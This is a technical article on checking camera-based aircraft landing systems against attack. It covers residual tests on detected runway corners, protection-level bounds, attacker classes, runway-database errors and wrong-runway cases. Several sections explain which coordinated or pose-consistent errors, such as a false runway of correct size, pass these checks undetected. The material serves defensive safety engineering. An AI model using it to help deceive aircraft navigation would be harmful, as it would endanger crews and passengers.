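# Sensor fusion and plausibility cross-checks as defenses against attacked aircraft vision

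## Camera-based landing and what an attacker can change

In vision-based landing, a forward-looking camera films the runway during the approach, a neural network finds the runway in each frame, and a geometric calculation estimates the aircraft's position from the runway's apparent position and shape. Airliners have landed themselves for decades, but they follow radio beams from the airport or corrected satellite signals. Thys, Macabiau and colleagues explain in *Vision-Integrated Systems for Safety-Critical Aviation Applications* why engineers now want a camera as well. Authorities are cutting back conventional radio aids, approaches increasingly depend on satellite navigation, and radio interference near an airport can interrupt that navigation during the approach.

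People on the ground can change what an aircraft's camera sees, and neural networks can give badly wrong answers to images designed to fool them. An aircraft on approach has several other ways to find its position, so the obvious defence is to compare the camera-based position estimate with the others. How well this works depends on how large an error can go undetected in each comparison and whether the attacker has also compromised the other source.

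### One approach, from 7 nautical miles out

The final segment of a precision approach starts about 7 nautical miles (13 km) from the runway threshold, the start of the landing surface. The aircraft descends in a straight line, usually at 3 degrees, towards an aiming point a short way down the runway. At the decision altitude, the crew must either have the runway in sight or go around. Thys and colleagues design for Category I, the least demanding class of precision approach, in which the decision altitude is at least 200 feet (61 m) above the runway.

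The following geometry assumes an airliner at a steady 140 knots (72 metres a second) and an aiming point 305 m past the threshold.

| Distance before the threshold | Height above the runway | Seconds to the aiming point |
|---|---|---|
| 13 km (7 nautical miles) | 695 m | 184 |
| 6 km | 330 m | 88 |
| 2.5 km | 147 m | 39 |
| 860 m (Category I decision height) | 61 m | 16 |
| 280 m | 31 m | 8 |

The camera helps over only part of this path. *LARD 2.0* (Bougacha, Delhomme and colleagues, 2026), a public set of about 110,000 synthetic runway images, defines the working range as 6,000 m to 280 m before the threshold, about 80 seconds of flight at this speed. The images are 1,024 pixels wide. With the 60-degree field of view in the paper's sample scenario, one pixel covers nearly 7 m at a threshold 6,000 m away, so a runway 45 m wide is about seven pixels across. At 280 m the same runway spans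 about 140 pixels. A sharper camera improves these figures, but precision still falls with distance. At long range, a shift of a pixel or two corresponds to many metres. Close in, the camera's estimate is precise enough to check tightly, but the crew have only seconds to act on an alarm.

### From image to position

Most designs split the work into stages. In the chain that Bougacha and colleagues adopt, an object detector first draws a box around the runway. The software crops the image to that box, and a second stage locates keypoints inside it, typically the four runway corners. The last stage does not need machine learning. It solves the perspective-n-point problem, which means calculating the camera's position from where known points on the ground appear in the image.

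Bruvik, Valentin and colleagues (2026), in *Protection Levels for Vision-Based Pose Estimation*, write this as a least-squares search:

$$\hat{\beta} = \arg\min_{\beta} \sum_{k} \left\| \hat{y}_k - \mathrm{proj}(\xi_k \mid \beta) \right\|^2_{\Sigma_k^{-1}}$$

Here β is the pose, six numbers that give the aircraft's position and orientation relative to the runway. The known location of keypoint k is ξ, and proj calculates the pixel at which that keypoint would appear from a given pose. The network's prediction of that pixel is ŷ. The network also estimates the prediction's uncertainty, Σ, so that less certain keypoints have less influence. The solver adjusts the pose until the calculated pixels are as close as possible to the predicted ones, and the remaining difference is the residual.

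The four runway corners give eight pixel coordinates for the six unknowns of position and orientation, which leaves two spare values for checking whether the corners are consistent with each other. If another sensor supplies the orientation, only three unknowns remain and there are five spare values. Extra keypoints help only if the network detects them separately. In *Vision-based Landing Guidance through Tracking and Orientation Estimation*, Ferreira, Pinto and colleagues give their solver six points but interpolate two of them from the corners, so those two add almost nothing that would help detect a misplaced corner. Their system also tracks the runway from frame to frame instead of searching each image afresh. This saves computation, but a wrong box in one frame affects where the software looks in the next.

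A filter, usually a Kalman filter, then smooths the sequence of measurements. It predicts the aircraft's next state from its motion and corrects the prediction with each new measurement. The difference between the measurement and the prediction is called the innovation. The filter moves its estimate by a fraction of the innovation, and the fraction is larger when the measurement comes with a small uncertainty. In *From Keypoints to Predictive Distributions*, Klushyn, Rivero Sesma and colleagues (2026) describe such a chain from an Airbus-led project. They show example images from San Francisco and Atlanta and use differential GPS as the reference for the true position. They warn that if the reported uncertainties are too small, the filter gives unreliable camera updates too much weight.

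*Predictive Uncertainty for Runtime Assurance of a Real-Time Computer Vision-Based Landing System* (Valentin, Katz and colleagues, 2025) points out that a network's uncertainty estimates are dependable only on the kind of data to which it generalises well. On other data, it can be highly confident and severely wrong. An attacker has good reason to look for images that cause such errors, so a landing system cannot rely on the network's stated confidence to detect an attack.

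### The other sources on board

Six other sources can take part in a check.

- An inertial measurement unit contains gyroscopes and accelerometers, from which a computer works out changes in orientation, velocity and position. It needs no outside signal, but its errors accumulate.
- A GNSS receiver calculates position from the timing of signals from navigation satellites such as those of GPS. SBAS supplies corrections and warnings by satellite, and GBAS supplies them from a station at the airport.
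- The instrument landing system (ILS) sends radio beams from the airport that give lateral and vertical deviation from the approach path.
- A radio altimeter times a radio echo from the ground and gives the height above whatever lies directly below.
- A barometric altimeter converts air pressure into altitude. It also keeps the vertical part of the inertial solution from drifting away.
- A runway database holds the coordinates of thresholds and corners. It measures nothing, but the pose solver depends on it, and Bougacha and colleagues found errors of typically a few metres in the open worldwide database with which they started.

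A good inertial unit can guide an aircraft for a limited time without other sensors. *Accuracy bounds of inertial-vision aircraft guidance during a precision approach* (2025) describes a system that combines a camera with an inertial unit whose angular drift is about 0.01 degrees an hour. The system met Category I accuracy when GNSS was available until the final approach segment. In longer outages, the camera slowed the drift but did not always keep the error within the required bounds.

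### Fusing sources and comparing them

Sensor fusion combines several sources into one estimate, usually with a Kalman filter or a neural network. When the sources' errors are small and unrelated, the estimate is more accurate than any single source. A cross-check compares one source's output with another's and raises an alarm when they differ too much, but it does not improve accuracy.

Sensor fusion and plausibility cross-checks can work against each other under attack, because a false measurement pulls the fused estimate towards it. Suppose an attacker makes the camera-based position estimate drift sideways by a small amount every second. With each reading, the filter slightly adjusts its position, velocity and sensor corrections, so the earlier false readings soon affect its prediction of the next one. Many filters reject a measurement whose innovation (its difference from the prediction)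 is too large, but here the innovation can stay small while the true error grows.

Keeping some sources separate avoids part of this. Thys and colleagues run two solutions in parallel, one from GNSS, the inertial unit and the barometric altimeter, and the other from the camera, the inertial unit and the same altimeter. They do this because accounting for the camera's failure modes in a single filter would tighten the requirements on the GNSS part. An engineer could also compare the two solutions, although in this design the camera-based solution replaces the GNSS-based one when GNSS goes out of service. The two are not fully independent, since they share the inertial unit and the altimeter.

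### What an attacker can change

A neural network computes its output from pixel values using a very large number of learned parameters, and ordinary training does not guarantee that similar images produce similar outputs. Durand, Dubois and Moss (2023), in *Formal and Practical Elements for the Certification of Machine Learning Systems*, use the term local instability for the failure in which a small change in the input produces a large change in the output. In an adversarial attack, the attacker deliberately searches for such a change. An attacker who has a copy of the network can calculate how each pixel influences the output, then alter many pixels slightly to push the output toward an error. Without a copy, the attacker can try variations of the image and observe the results. The altered image may contain noise too faint to notice, or a visible pattern that is meaningless to a person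 but changes the network's output.

Researchers disagree somewhat about how seriously to take this for landing. *Federated Adversarial Learning for Robust Autonomous Landing Runway Detection* (2024) lists robustness to adversarial attacks among three significant challenges for runway detectors. Durand and colleagues thought such attacks were unlikely to affect image formation at the scale of an airport, and wanted robustness mainly because small variations also occur in normal operation. Their doubt is reasonable for faint pixel noise, which an outsider can't easily put into an aircraft's camera, but less convincing for light or markings on the ground. An attacker who can place those may not need to exploit the network's instability. If the scene contains a convincing runway in the wrong place, the network can locate its corners perfectly and the solver will still return a false pose.

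For the design of a cross-check, the useful way to classify attackers is by the sources that they can reach.

- A scene attacker can alter only what the camera sees, such as markings, lights or objects in its view. The radio signals stay genuine.
- A radio attacker can alter only the radio signals that the aircraft receives. Jamming drowns a signal so that the source drops out, while spoofing supplies a false signal that the receiver accepts. GNSS, ILS and the radio altimeter all depend on such signals.
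- A combined attacker can alter the scene and the radio signals in a coordinated way, so that the camera and the source beside it may agree on the same false position.

Comparing the camera with GNSS can expose a scene attacker or a spoofer acting alone, if the false shift exceeds the check's tolerance. The comparison may find no disagreement under a combined attack. Jamming GNSS can also defeat the check, because the aircraft then has no GNSS position to compare with its camera. The inertial unit and barometric altimeter are useful here largely because none of the three attackers can alter them directly. An attacker who can rewrite the runway database or tamper with the network's training data falls outside these three classes and requires other defences.

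### Integrity, and how an attack differs from a fault

Integrity is the trust that navigation output is correct, or that an alarm will come in time if it is not. The alert limit is the largest navigation error an operation can tolerate without an alarm. If the error exceeds this limit and no alarm comes, the crew are flying on what the standards call hazardous misleading information.

Thys and colleagues start from one aircraft loss in 100 million approaches and derive navigation system limits of 3.5 × 10⁻⁷ per approach for a failure of integrity and 10⁻⁴ for a loss of continuity, meaning guidance that stops partway. The continuity limit is nearly 300 times the integrity limit. A crew that loses guidance in the last seconds can often continue by eye, whereas a misled crew may have no sign that anything is wrong. This favours checks that alarm readily, although an attacker who only wants to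 stop aircraft landing could exploit that.

Such budgets depend on how often failures occur. Thys and colleagues lacked operational experience to draw on, so they assume that visual observation fails in 1.6 of every 10,000 approaches. They divide the permitted risk by that rate to find what fraction of those failures a monitor may miss. An attack has no comparable rate, and its probability is one on the flight the attacker has chosen. Even if all the risk they allow for this part of the system were assigned to the monitor, it could miss no more than two attacks in ten million, and demonstrating that by trial would take millions of attacked approaches.

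An attacker also chooses the form of the error. Bruvik and colleagues show from the algebra of the residual that some combinations of keypoint errors fit a different pose exactly, so the solver returns the wrong pose and the residual does not change. Random faults will seldom produce such a combination, but an attacker can try to produce one. If any fault were possible, the bound on the pose error would be infinite, so the method considers a fixed list of faults and assigns each a probability. The resulting bound, called the protection level, covers undetected faults of those kinds. Bruvik and colleagues count spoofing among the faults of satellite measurements, which describes its effect well enough, but the protection level covers spoofing only where it resembles a fault on the list.

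The same problem affects combinations of sources. Designers can treat two independent faults on one approach as extremely rare because the probability of both is the product of two small probabilities. An attacker who targets both sources can make the faults happen together, so they are no longer independent.

### Where vision-based landing stands in late 2026

Vision-based landing has flown many times but remains experimental. Airbus (2026) described its system in June as "still in the research phase and far from commercial certification". Its first large project, ATTOL, began in 2018. ASDNews' *Airbus Concludes ATTOL With Fully Autonomous Flight Tests* (2020) reports more than 500 test flights. About 450 of them gathered video, and six, with five take-offs and landings each, tested autonomous flight. A current Airbus project, Optimate, is due to end with an automated gate-to-gate mission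 on an A350 test aircraft. Air & Space Magazine's *Automated Landings—Even at Small Airports—Are About to Get Easier* describes a four-seat Diamond DA42 that landed in Austria without pilot assistance, using optical sensing and GPS.

Regulators have not yet settled the rules. The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA, 2026) published proposed specifications for trustworthy AI in November 2025 and a further draft of its guidance in June 2026. In September, according to AVweb's *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit*, the agency had yet to respond to comments on the proposal, and a second proposal for individual areas of aviation was to follow. EASA already uses landing guidance as an example application. AIN (2024) places the system Daedalean was developing at Level 1A, within the category in which AI assists a human. In the United States, *Safety Assurance for Artificial Intelligence/Machine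 Learning in Safety Critical Airborne Systems* (2026) concludes that safety assurance and certification need significant advances before such systems can enter safety-critical use. The Federal Aviation Administration also holds, on its *Technical Discipline* page for machine learning, that traditional design assurance is not enough.

The automatic landing systems in service steer by radio. Airliners landing in very low visibility generally follow ILS beams and use a radio altimeter near the ground. Garmin Autoland, an emergency system for smaller aircraft whose pilot can no longer fly, was certified in May 2020. *More Than 2,500 Aircraft Now Equipped With Garmin Autoland* (Daleo, 2026) reports that more than 2,500 aircraft carried the system by October 2026, with one recorded real-world activation. AviationPros' *Garmin Revolutionizes the Aviation Industry with the First Autoland System*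 says that it needs a runway with a GPS approach that gives lateral and vertical guidance. Many commercial aircraft carry cameras, but these mainly help pilots see their surroundings, and Thys and colleagues note that they rarely count towards permission to fly an operation.

No one appears to have publicly reported an attack on a camera-based aircraft landing system in service. This is weak evidence that such systems are safe, because almost none are in service.

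## Checking the detected runway against the surveyed runway

A runway has a known length and width, so software can test whether the four corners the network found could be that runway seen from some camera position. This check needs only the database record and the image, and it can run on every frame. It can expose a misplaced corner, but not a runway of the right shape in the wrong place, because those corners would still match the view from another camera position.

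### The residual test

Satellite receivers have long used a similar test called RAIM (receiver autonomous integrity monitoring), which finds faulty satellite measurements by testing redundant ones against each other. Valentin and colleagues adapted it to runway corners. For each frame, the software does the following:

1. It takes the surveyed coordinates of the four corners from the runway database.
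2. It finds the pose that best fits the network's pixel positions, using the least-squares search described earlier.
3. It projects the surveyed corners back into the image from that pose.
4. It subtracts these projections from the network's positions, which gives eight residuals, two for each corner.
5. It divides each residual by the uncertainty that the network predicted for it, then squares the results and adds them up.
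6. It rejects the frame if the sum exceeds a threshold.

$$T = \sum_{i=1}^{8} \left(\frac{r_i}{\sigma_i}\right)^2 > \tau$$

Here r is a residual, σ its predicted standard deviation and τ the threshold. If the pixel errors are independent and Gaussian, with the predicted sizes, T follows a chi-squared distribution with two degrees of freedom, because fitting the pose to four corners leaves two spare values. T then exceeds τ by chance with probability e^(−τ/2), so a false-alarm rate of 1 in 100,000 gives a threshold of −2 ln(0.00001), or about 23.

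That rate applies to a single frame. Over 80 seconds at 30 frames a second, the software tests 2,400 frames, and if their errors were independent, about 2.4% of approaches would have a false alarm. The continuity limit in the budget described earlier is 1 in 10,000 approaches. Under the same assumption, meeting that limit would require a threshold of about 34. In practice, successive frames share many of their errors, so the true false-alarm rate is below 2.4%. A designer could also require several failed frames in a row, but the alarm would then come later.

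When the solver adjusts the pose to fit the coordinates, it absorbs much of any error in them. If all eight coordinates have the same uncertainty, an error in one of them adds on average a quarter of its square to T. With uncertainties of one pixel, a coordinate of average sensitivity must therefore be wrong by nearly 10 pixels before T reaches 23. If the inertial unit supplies the orientation, five degrees of freedom remain and the threshold for the same false-alarm rate rises to about 31, but an error of about 7 pixels is enough to reach it.

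The paper's pseudocode for the test needs two corrections before an engineer implements it. First, the pseudocode rejects a frame when the chi-squared probability density is high, but with two degrees of freedom the density is highest at zero residual. The paper's text and results make clear that large residuals should cause rejection. Second, the pseudocode removes the pose-dependent part of the residuals before dividing by the uncertainties. Bruvik and colleagues divide first, which is necessary for the test statistic to follow a chi-squared distribution when the uncertainties differ.

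### Results on runway images

Valentin and colleagues trained and tested their networks on the original LARD dataset, the predecessor of LARD 2.0, with 10,093 training images and 1,261 validation images. They cropped each image to a square of 224 by 224 pixels around the runway, shrinking the image first if the runway did not fit. With a conventional output layer, three standard networks located the corners with mean errors of 1.5, 2.5 and 10.6 pixels. Replacing that layer with a soft argmax, which calculates each corner's position as a weighted average over a map of likely locations, reduced the errors to 0.8, 0.65 and 0.5 pixels. These are probably pixels of the cropped image, which can each cover several pixels of the original. All the models ran at 30 to 60 frames a second on a consumer laptop.

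The remaining experiments used the smallest network, whose predicted standard deviations were typically about one pixel. Its predictions were well calibrated, meaning that the errors fell within the predicted ranges about as often as they should. It was still slightly overconfident, so the paper suggests enlarging each standard deviation by about 20% for safety-critical use. Without this correction, if the true errors are 20% larger than predicted, T grows by a factor of 1.44, and the false-alarm rate at a threshold of 23 rises from 1 in 100,000 to about 1 in 3,000.

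The paper recommends slight underconfidence to preserve the test's sensitivity, but its formula implies that overestimated uncertainties make the test less sensitive. This loss of sensitivity matters for security because the same network supplies both the corner positions and their uncertainties. An attack that doubled the reported uncertainties would cut T to a quarter for the same residuals, so the system should also reject frames whose uncertainties exceed a fixed limit.

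In one case, the network had placed the far end of a runway 184 m too close. To test fault detection, the researchers imposed the same error on the far corners in all the validation cases and recalculated T. The T values for the faulty cases were clearly separate from those for the normal cases, which closely followed the theoretical chi-squared curve. No single pose fitted both the correct near corners and the misplaced far ones.

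This is good evidence that the test detects a gross error in one part of the runway. It is weaker evidence about attacks, because the experiment covered one size of error and nobody searched for errors that would pass the test. The researchers also cropped the images using the known runway location, so the software could not choose the wrong object.

The result also depends on the camera and the distance. Bruvik and colleagues simulate a camera with a 25 mm lens and pixels 3.4 micrometres wide, which gives a focal length of about 7,350 pixels. Suppose this camera is on a 3-degree approach, 1 km before a runway 50 m wide and 3 km long, with uncertainties of one pixel. A 184 m error in the far end would then add only about 10 to T, well short of 23, so the test would miss it. The solver would absorb most of the error by placing the aircraft about a metre too low and tilting it slightly, which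 would do little harm.

Even without a fault, ordinary pixel errors can do more harm than that. Theau and Ducoffe (2026), in *Robust Validation to Geometric Perturbations for Autonomous Pose Estimation*, ran a corner-detecting network and a pose solver on 1,000 images from LARD 2.0. The median position error was about 200 m, or 5.9% in relative terms. With the labelled corners instead of the network's, it was still about 70 m. Much of this is probably error in the distance to the runway, which is hard to determine from a long, narrow shape seen almost end-on. A low T shows that the corners are consistent with one another, but the position can still be well off.

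### Errors that leave no residual

Take the same camera, pointing straight along the runway, with the near corners 1 km away and the far corners 4 km away. Suppose that an error moves the near corners 73.5 pixels to the right and the far corners 18.4 pixels to the right. An aircraft 10 m further left would have exactly this view:

$$\frac{7350 \times 10}{1000} = 73.5 \qquad\qquad \frac{7350 \times 10}{4000} \approx 18.4$$

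The solver therefore places the aircraft 10 m to the left of its true position. All four corners fit this estimate, and the displacement adds nothing to T. A pilot or autopilot following the estimate would steer 10 m to the right of the centreline, on a runway that extends 25 m to each side.

The same thing happens with any error that matches a change of pose. Six numbers describe the pose, so the solver can absorb six independent patterns of corner movement and any combination of them. For instance, moving all four corners 73.5 pixels to the right gives almost exactly the same view as turning the camera 0.6 degrees to the left. Using the orientation from the inertial unit rules out such a turn, so a uniform shift of more than about 5 pixels would raise an alarm. This doesn't help detect the 10 m sideways error, which involves no rotation.

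Valentin and colleagues acknowledge that their test weakens as the pixel errors of the corners become more correlated, and that perfectly correlated errors can leave no residual. The test measures disagreement among the corners, which arises when independent errors move them in different directions and no single pose fits them all. If a single cause moves all the corners together in a way that matches a change of pose, the test measures no disagreement. A shifted camera mount or software that puts the cropped image back in the wrong place could do this. Bruvik and colleagues' method accepts known correlations between errors, which helps to set the false-alarm rate correctly, but no weighting can reveal an error that leaves no residual.

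An error in only two corners can also pass the check. In the example above, on a 3-degree approach, moving only the far corners about 55 pixels down the image gives the view from an aircraft 10 m lower with its nose about half a degree higher. Bruvik and colleagues therefore count a fault as detectable only if the remaining good corners alone can determine the pose. Two good corners give four coordinates, which are too few to solve for the pose's six unknowns, so a four-corner test can be relied on to detect a fault in only one corner. Knowing the aircraft's orientation does help here, because the solver can no longer fit the far corners by raising its estimate of the pitch.

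An attacker who alters pixels has to find one of these patterns, but a false runway of the right dimensions produces one automatically. The residual test uses the surveyed runway's dimensions but not its geographic location, which the software uses only afterwards to convert a position relative to the runway into coordinates.

### Errors in the runway record

If a record puts the whole runway 5 m too far east, the aircraft's calculated coordinates are also 5 m too far east, and there is no residual. If the autopilot steers by those coordinates towards a path from the same record, the two errors cancel. But when the software compares the camera-derived position with GNSS, which does not depend on the record, a correct camera appears to be 5 m out.

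The check also misses scale errors in the runway record. A camera image contains no absolute size, so the size has to come from the record. If the recorded length and width are both 10% too large, every calculated distance, including the height above the runway, is also 10% too large, and T does not change.

An error in a single surveyed corner changes the runway's expected shape and can cause false alarms. At 1 km, a sideways error of 3 m spans 22 pixels for the long-lens camera above but fewer than 3 for a camera with the wide-angle LARD 2.0 image format, so the long-lens camera needs a more accurate survey.

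The errors that Bougacha and colleagues found in the open worldwide database could grow when an airport repainted its markings. To correct the coordinates, the researchers took images from a virtual camera above each runway threshold and discarded the poor ones by hand. A detector trained on 500 hand-labelled threshold markings then found the corners, and software converted their pixel positions into coordinates. The researchers had to build a separate set of coordinates for each image source. These sets are suitable for labelling synthetic images, where the coordinates must match the picture, but an aircraft needs surveyed coordinates that match the ground.

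Official data are more accurate. *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2022/938* (2022) sets the following requirements for published aerodrome data, where "critical" is the strictest integrity class and "routine" is the least strict.

| Item | Required accuracy | Integrity class |
|---|---|---|
| Threshold position | 1 m | Critical |
| Runway end position | 1 m | Critical |
| Centreline elevation | 0.25 m | Critical |
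| Runway width | 1 m | Essential |
| Distance of a displaced threshold | 1 m | Routine |
| Runway outline, painted markings, edge lights | None stated | None stated |

The items with a stated accuracy do not include the four runway corners that the camera check needs. A designer must calculate them from the centreline points and the width, or pay for a separate survey. A 1 m error covers 7 pixels at 1 km with the long lens, so the test must allow for survey error as well as the network's uncertainty. Survey error is the same in every frame, so averaging over frames does not reduce it.

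Airports sometimes displace a runway's threshold, for example during construction. They move the start of the landing surface along the pavement and repaint the markings to match. An aircraft with a record from before the change would then compare the new markings with the old coordinates. Depending on which markings the network uses as corners, this could cause a false alarm or shift the calculated position.

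Nobody appears to have published a test of a vision-based landing system with a deliberately altered runway record. The geometry suggests that the residual test would offer little protection, because an attacker who can edit the record can move or rescale the whole runway. Protection has to come from how organisations produce and deliver the data. Durand and colleagues cite DO-200B, an industry standard for handling aeronautical data. A digital signature lets the aircraft detect changes made after the supplier signed the file, but not earlier mistakes or malicious edits. Comparing records from two suppliers helps only if the records come from different surveys.

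### The wrong runway, or a taxiway

Pilots sometimes line up with the wrong surface, and software can make the same mistake. AVweb's 2018 article *FAA Warns Against Wrong-Surface Landings* reports that the FAA counted 596 aircraft in the United States that had landed or almost landed on the wrong runway or at the wrong airport in the previous two years. About 75% of the incidents involved parallel runways.

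Parallel runways of equal size are the worst case for the residual test. If the network detects the right-hand runway but the software uses the left-hand runway's record, the fit is perfect and the position is wrong by the distance between the runways. The original LARD images covered only single-runway airports, so Valentin and colleagues' results do not address this mistake. Bougacha and colleagues note that airports with two or more runways handle 80% of commercial traffic, and they added such airports to LARD 2.0.

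Their results also show why training alone is unlikely to solve the problem. They trained one detector only on runways for which the aircraft was inside a normal approach path. On test images, it still found more than half of the 8,178 runways for which the aircraft was just outside that path. Theau and Ducoffe's chain then keeps the candidate with the highest confidence. A small change in the image can give a different candidate the highest confidence, which makes the calculated position jump. *Robust Vision-Based Runway Detection through Conformal Prediction and Conformal mAP* (2025) notes more generally that detection errors carry through to the corners and the pose.

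A taxiway usually differs in width from the runway, so comparing the detected width with the surveyed width can help tell them apart. *Close proximity to an aircraft on a taxiway during approach* (ATSB, 2025), an Australian Transport Safety Bureau report, describes an incident at Launceston, Tasmania, on 13 June 2025. The pilot of a Pilatus PC-12 with four passengers was flying almost directly into a low sun. At about 750 feet the aircraft began to drift left, and the pilot lined up with a 23 m wide taxiway beside the 45 m wide runway. After a flying instructor in a Cessna waiting on the taxiway made a radio call, the PC-12 turned towards the runway. It crossed the taxiway about 45 feet up and 15 m behind the holding point where the Cessna stood, and then went around. The investigators thought the navigation instruments were probably showing the deviation throughout, but the pilot was looking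 outside.

Suppose a network had marked the ends of that taxiway as the runway's corners from 1 km away on a 3-degree approach. The runway is about 2 km long, and the taxiway runs its full length. With one-pixel uncertainties and no random noise, the best fits to the runway's dimensions give these approximate values.

| Camera | Orientation | T | Threshold | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Long lens (focal length 7,350 pixels) | Estimated from the image | 350 | 23 | Alarm |
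| LARD 2.0 format | Estimated from the image | 5 | 23 | No alarm |
| LARD 2.0 format | Supplied by the inertial unit | 84 | 31 | Alarm |

In the case with no alarm, the solver fits the narrow taxiway as a full-width runway farther away. It places the aircraft about 2 km out and nearly 190 m up, when the aircraft is 1 km out and 68 m up. That pose requires a camera angle more than a degree away from the true one, so a good inertial orientation exposes the error. With a wide-angle camera, supplying the orientation may help more than improving the corner detector.

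The software also needs a reliable way to choose the record. The crew can select the runway, or the flight plan can supply it. The software can also use the GNSS position, but a false position could then lead it to the wrong record. If the camera sees both parallel runways, the software can fit both at once and confirm which is on the left. With only one in view, it would have to read the painted runway number and letter, which are legible only at fairly short range.

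### Markings, lights and more keypoints

Each extra keypoint adds two measurements and no new unknowns, so ten keypoints leave 14 degrees of freedom. Bruvik and colleagues show that when the full pose is unknown, a test needs at least five keypoints to cover simultaneous faults in two of them. They suggest adding threshold markings and line angles, and they simulate further points along the runway edges. The points should cover the whole runway, since a cluster at one end adds less information about the pose.

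More keypoints do not remove the blind spot. If 30 points all move as they would for an aircraft 10 m to the left, T still does not change. More keypoints do make partial attacks harder, because someone who makes the runway's edges appear in the wrong place must also move the centreline, touchdown markings and lights by matching amounts, or the test will find a disagreement. This benefit depends on the keypoints failing independently. A single network working from one cropped image may misplace all of them for the same reason. Bruvik and colleagues assume independent faults partly because no measured fault rates exist for such networks.

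Lights are useful because they look different from paint and a separate detector can find them. At night they may be the only visible features. The European rules include the position of each edge light and centreline light in the published data but state no accuracy, so the lights would need their own survey. Many runways also have a precision approach path indicator, a row of lights beside the runway that appear red or white depending on the viewing angle. A camera could use these colours to roughly check the glide path without relying on the runway's shape. A scene attacker could imitate these lights too, but would have to make them agree with the false runway.

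### Matching the whole scene

A synthetic vision system uses stored data and the aircraft's estimated position to draw the terrain and runway that a pilot should see. Software can compare this drawing with the camera image. The comparison includes roads, buildings, taxiways and hills as well as the runway, and unlike the residual test, it can use the runway's location. A false runway 200 m to one side might have the correct dimensions but be in the wrong place relative to the terminal.

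*Certified Vision-based State Estimation for Autonomous Landing Systems using Reachability Analysis* (Santa Cruz and Shoukry, 2023) describes a method that compares the image with a model of only the runway. The method uses an event camera, which records changes in brightness, and reduces its output to black-and-white images. The software divides the possible aircraft positions and pitch angles into small regions. For each region, it calculates which pixels the runway's edge lines could occupy, discards the rest of the image, and checks whether what remains has the geometry of a runway. The regions that pass form a set of possible aircraft states. If a separate neural network's estimate is outside this set, the software replaces it with the centre of the set.

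The method has a mathematical bound on the error, which the residual test alone does not provide. The bound assumes that nothing else in the scene resembles a runway and that there is no clutter in the pixels around the real one. Both assumptions are reasonable for ordinary buildings and roads. An attacker who alters the scene would try to violate both, and a parallel runway violates the first even without an attack.

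Matching a wider scene depends less on one object but adds new sources of error. When Bougacha and colleagues rendered the same coordinates in five image sources, objects appeared in slightly different places. They attribute this to misaligned satellite images, differing ground elevations and simplified geometry. Snow, new buildings and darkness would add to the differences. The comparison therefore needs a tolerance, and a small displacement can fall within it. The check may be better at catching a wrong runway hundreds of metres away than a 10 m sideways error.

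In the early 2000s, engineers at Ohio University, working with NASA, studied the related problem of checking during flight whether the terrain database behind a synthetic vision display was correct. Their monitor calculated the elevation of the ground below by subtracting the radio altimeter's height above the ground from the GPS altitude. It repeated this along the flight path to produce a terrain profile, which it compared with the one in the database. A consistent difference indicated an error in the database or in one of the sensors.

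This approach can check stored terrain without the camera, so altering the scene in the camera's view does not affect it. It works best over hills, where a sideways shift in the database changes the profile. Over flat ground, the profile looks much the same after a shift of tens of metres, and the last kilometres before a runway are often flat. The monitor can still detect an error in stored elevation there, but it is a weak check on whether the runway's corners are in the right place. It also relies on GPS and the radio altimeter, both of which an attacker can interfere with by radio.

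## Calculating how large an undetected error could be

The calculated position can still be wrong when the residual test passes, because ordinary pixel errors may have added up or a corner may be misplaced by too little to raise an alarm. A protection level bounds the error in both cases. Bruvik and colleagues calculate one for each of the six pose components from a single image, then compare it with the alert limit. If the protection level exceeds the limit, the aircraft has to rely on other instruments, even if the position calculated from the image is correct.

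### Deriving the bound

The derivation assumes that a small change in pose moves each corner in the image by a proportional amount:

$$z = Hx + v + f$$

For four corners, z contains eight numbers. Each is the difference between a pixel coordinate predicted by the network and the same coordinate calculated from the estimated pose, divided by the coordinate's predicted standard deviation. The vector x is the difference between the true pose and the estimate. The matrix H has a row for each coordinate and a column for each pose component, and each entry is how far the coordinate moves per unit change in the component. The noise v has a standard deviation of 1, and the fault f is the additional error of any misplaced corner.

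The solver turns the coordinate errors v + f into a pose error H†(v + f), where H† = (HᵀH)⁻¹Hᵀ. The residual, (I − HH†)(v + f), where I is the identity matrix, is the part of the coordinate errors that the solver cannot fit by changing the pose. The test statistic T from the previous section is the squared length of this residual.

The next step is to list the faults that the bound will cover. Each hypothesis is a set S of faulty keypoints, with all the others good. If each of n keypoints fails independently with probability p, the probability of a hypothesis with |S| faulty keypoints is

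$$P(S) = p^{|S|}(1-p)^{n-|S|}$$

Bruvik and colleagues assume that p, the probability that a given corner is faulty, is 1 in 10,000. The test can cover only one faulty corner at a time, so the four corners give four fault hypotheses, with a combined probability of about 4 in 10,000. The probability that two or more corners are faulty at once is about 6 in 100 million. The algorithm cannot monitor those cases, so it subtracts their probability from the risk budget.

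The budget, written R here, is the permitted probability that the pose error exceeds its bound without an alarm. The paper sets it at 1 in 100,000 and, having no fault statistics to guide the choice, gives half to noise and half to faults. Dividing the fault half by the probability of a fault gives the fraction of faults that the test may miss:

$$P_{MD} = \frac{R/2}{\sum_S P(S)} \approx \frac{5\times10^{-6}}{4\times10^{-4}} \approx \frac{1}{80}$$

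Some faults do more harm than others for the same residual. For pose component j, the slope g measures the pose error gained per unit of visible residual:

$$g_{S,j} = \frac{|e_j^{\top}H^{\dagger}f|}{\|(I-HH^{\dagger})f\|}$$

The vector e_j picks out component j. The denominator, λ, is the length of the part of the fault that remains in the residual. The method takes the steepest slope, ḡ, over every direction in which the keypoints in S could move. Bruvik and colleagues give a matrix formula for it, which is equivalent to

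$$\bar{g}_{S,j}^{\,2} = \sigma_{j,-S}^2 - \sigma_j^2$$

Here σ_j is the standard deviation of component j when the solver uses every keypoint, and σ_{j,−S} is the standard deviation when it leaves out the keypoints in S. A fault in a corner is therefore most dangerous when the estimate is much less precise without that corner.

The fault's direction determines the harm per unit of residual, but the algorithm must still find the fault's size. When a fault is present, T follows a noncentral chi-squared distribution, which shifts upwards as λ grows. The algorithm searches for the value λ̄ at which T stays below the threshold τ with probability P_MD. For four corners and a threshold of 23, λ̄ is about 7.0. The test misses larger faults with a probability below P_MD.

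The protection level adds the fault term to a noise term:

$$PL_j = \bar{\lambda}\,\max_S \bar{g}_{S,j} + k\,\sigma_j$$

The multiplier k comes from the noise half of the budget. It is about 4.56 because a Gaussian error exceeds 4.56 standard deviations in either direction about five times in a million.

### The bound on a simulated approach

Bruvik and colleagues applied the formula to a simulated runway 50 m wide and 3 km long, using the long-lens camera described earlier and assuming one pixel of noise in each coordinate. At 2 km from the threshold on a 3-degree approach, the bound on the error in distance along the runway exceeds 700 m.

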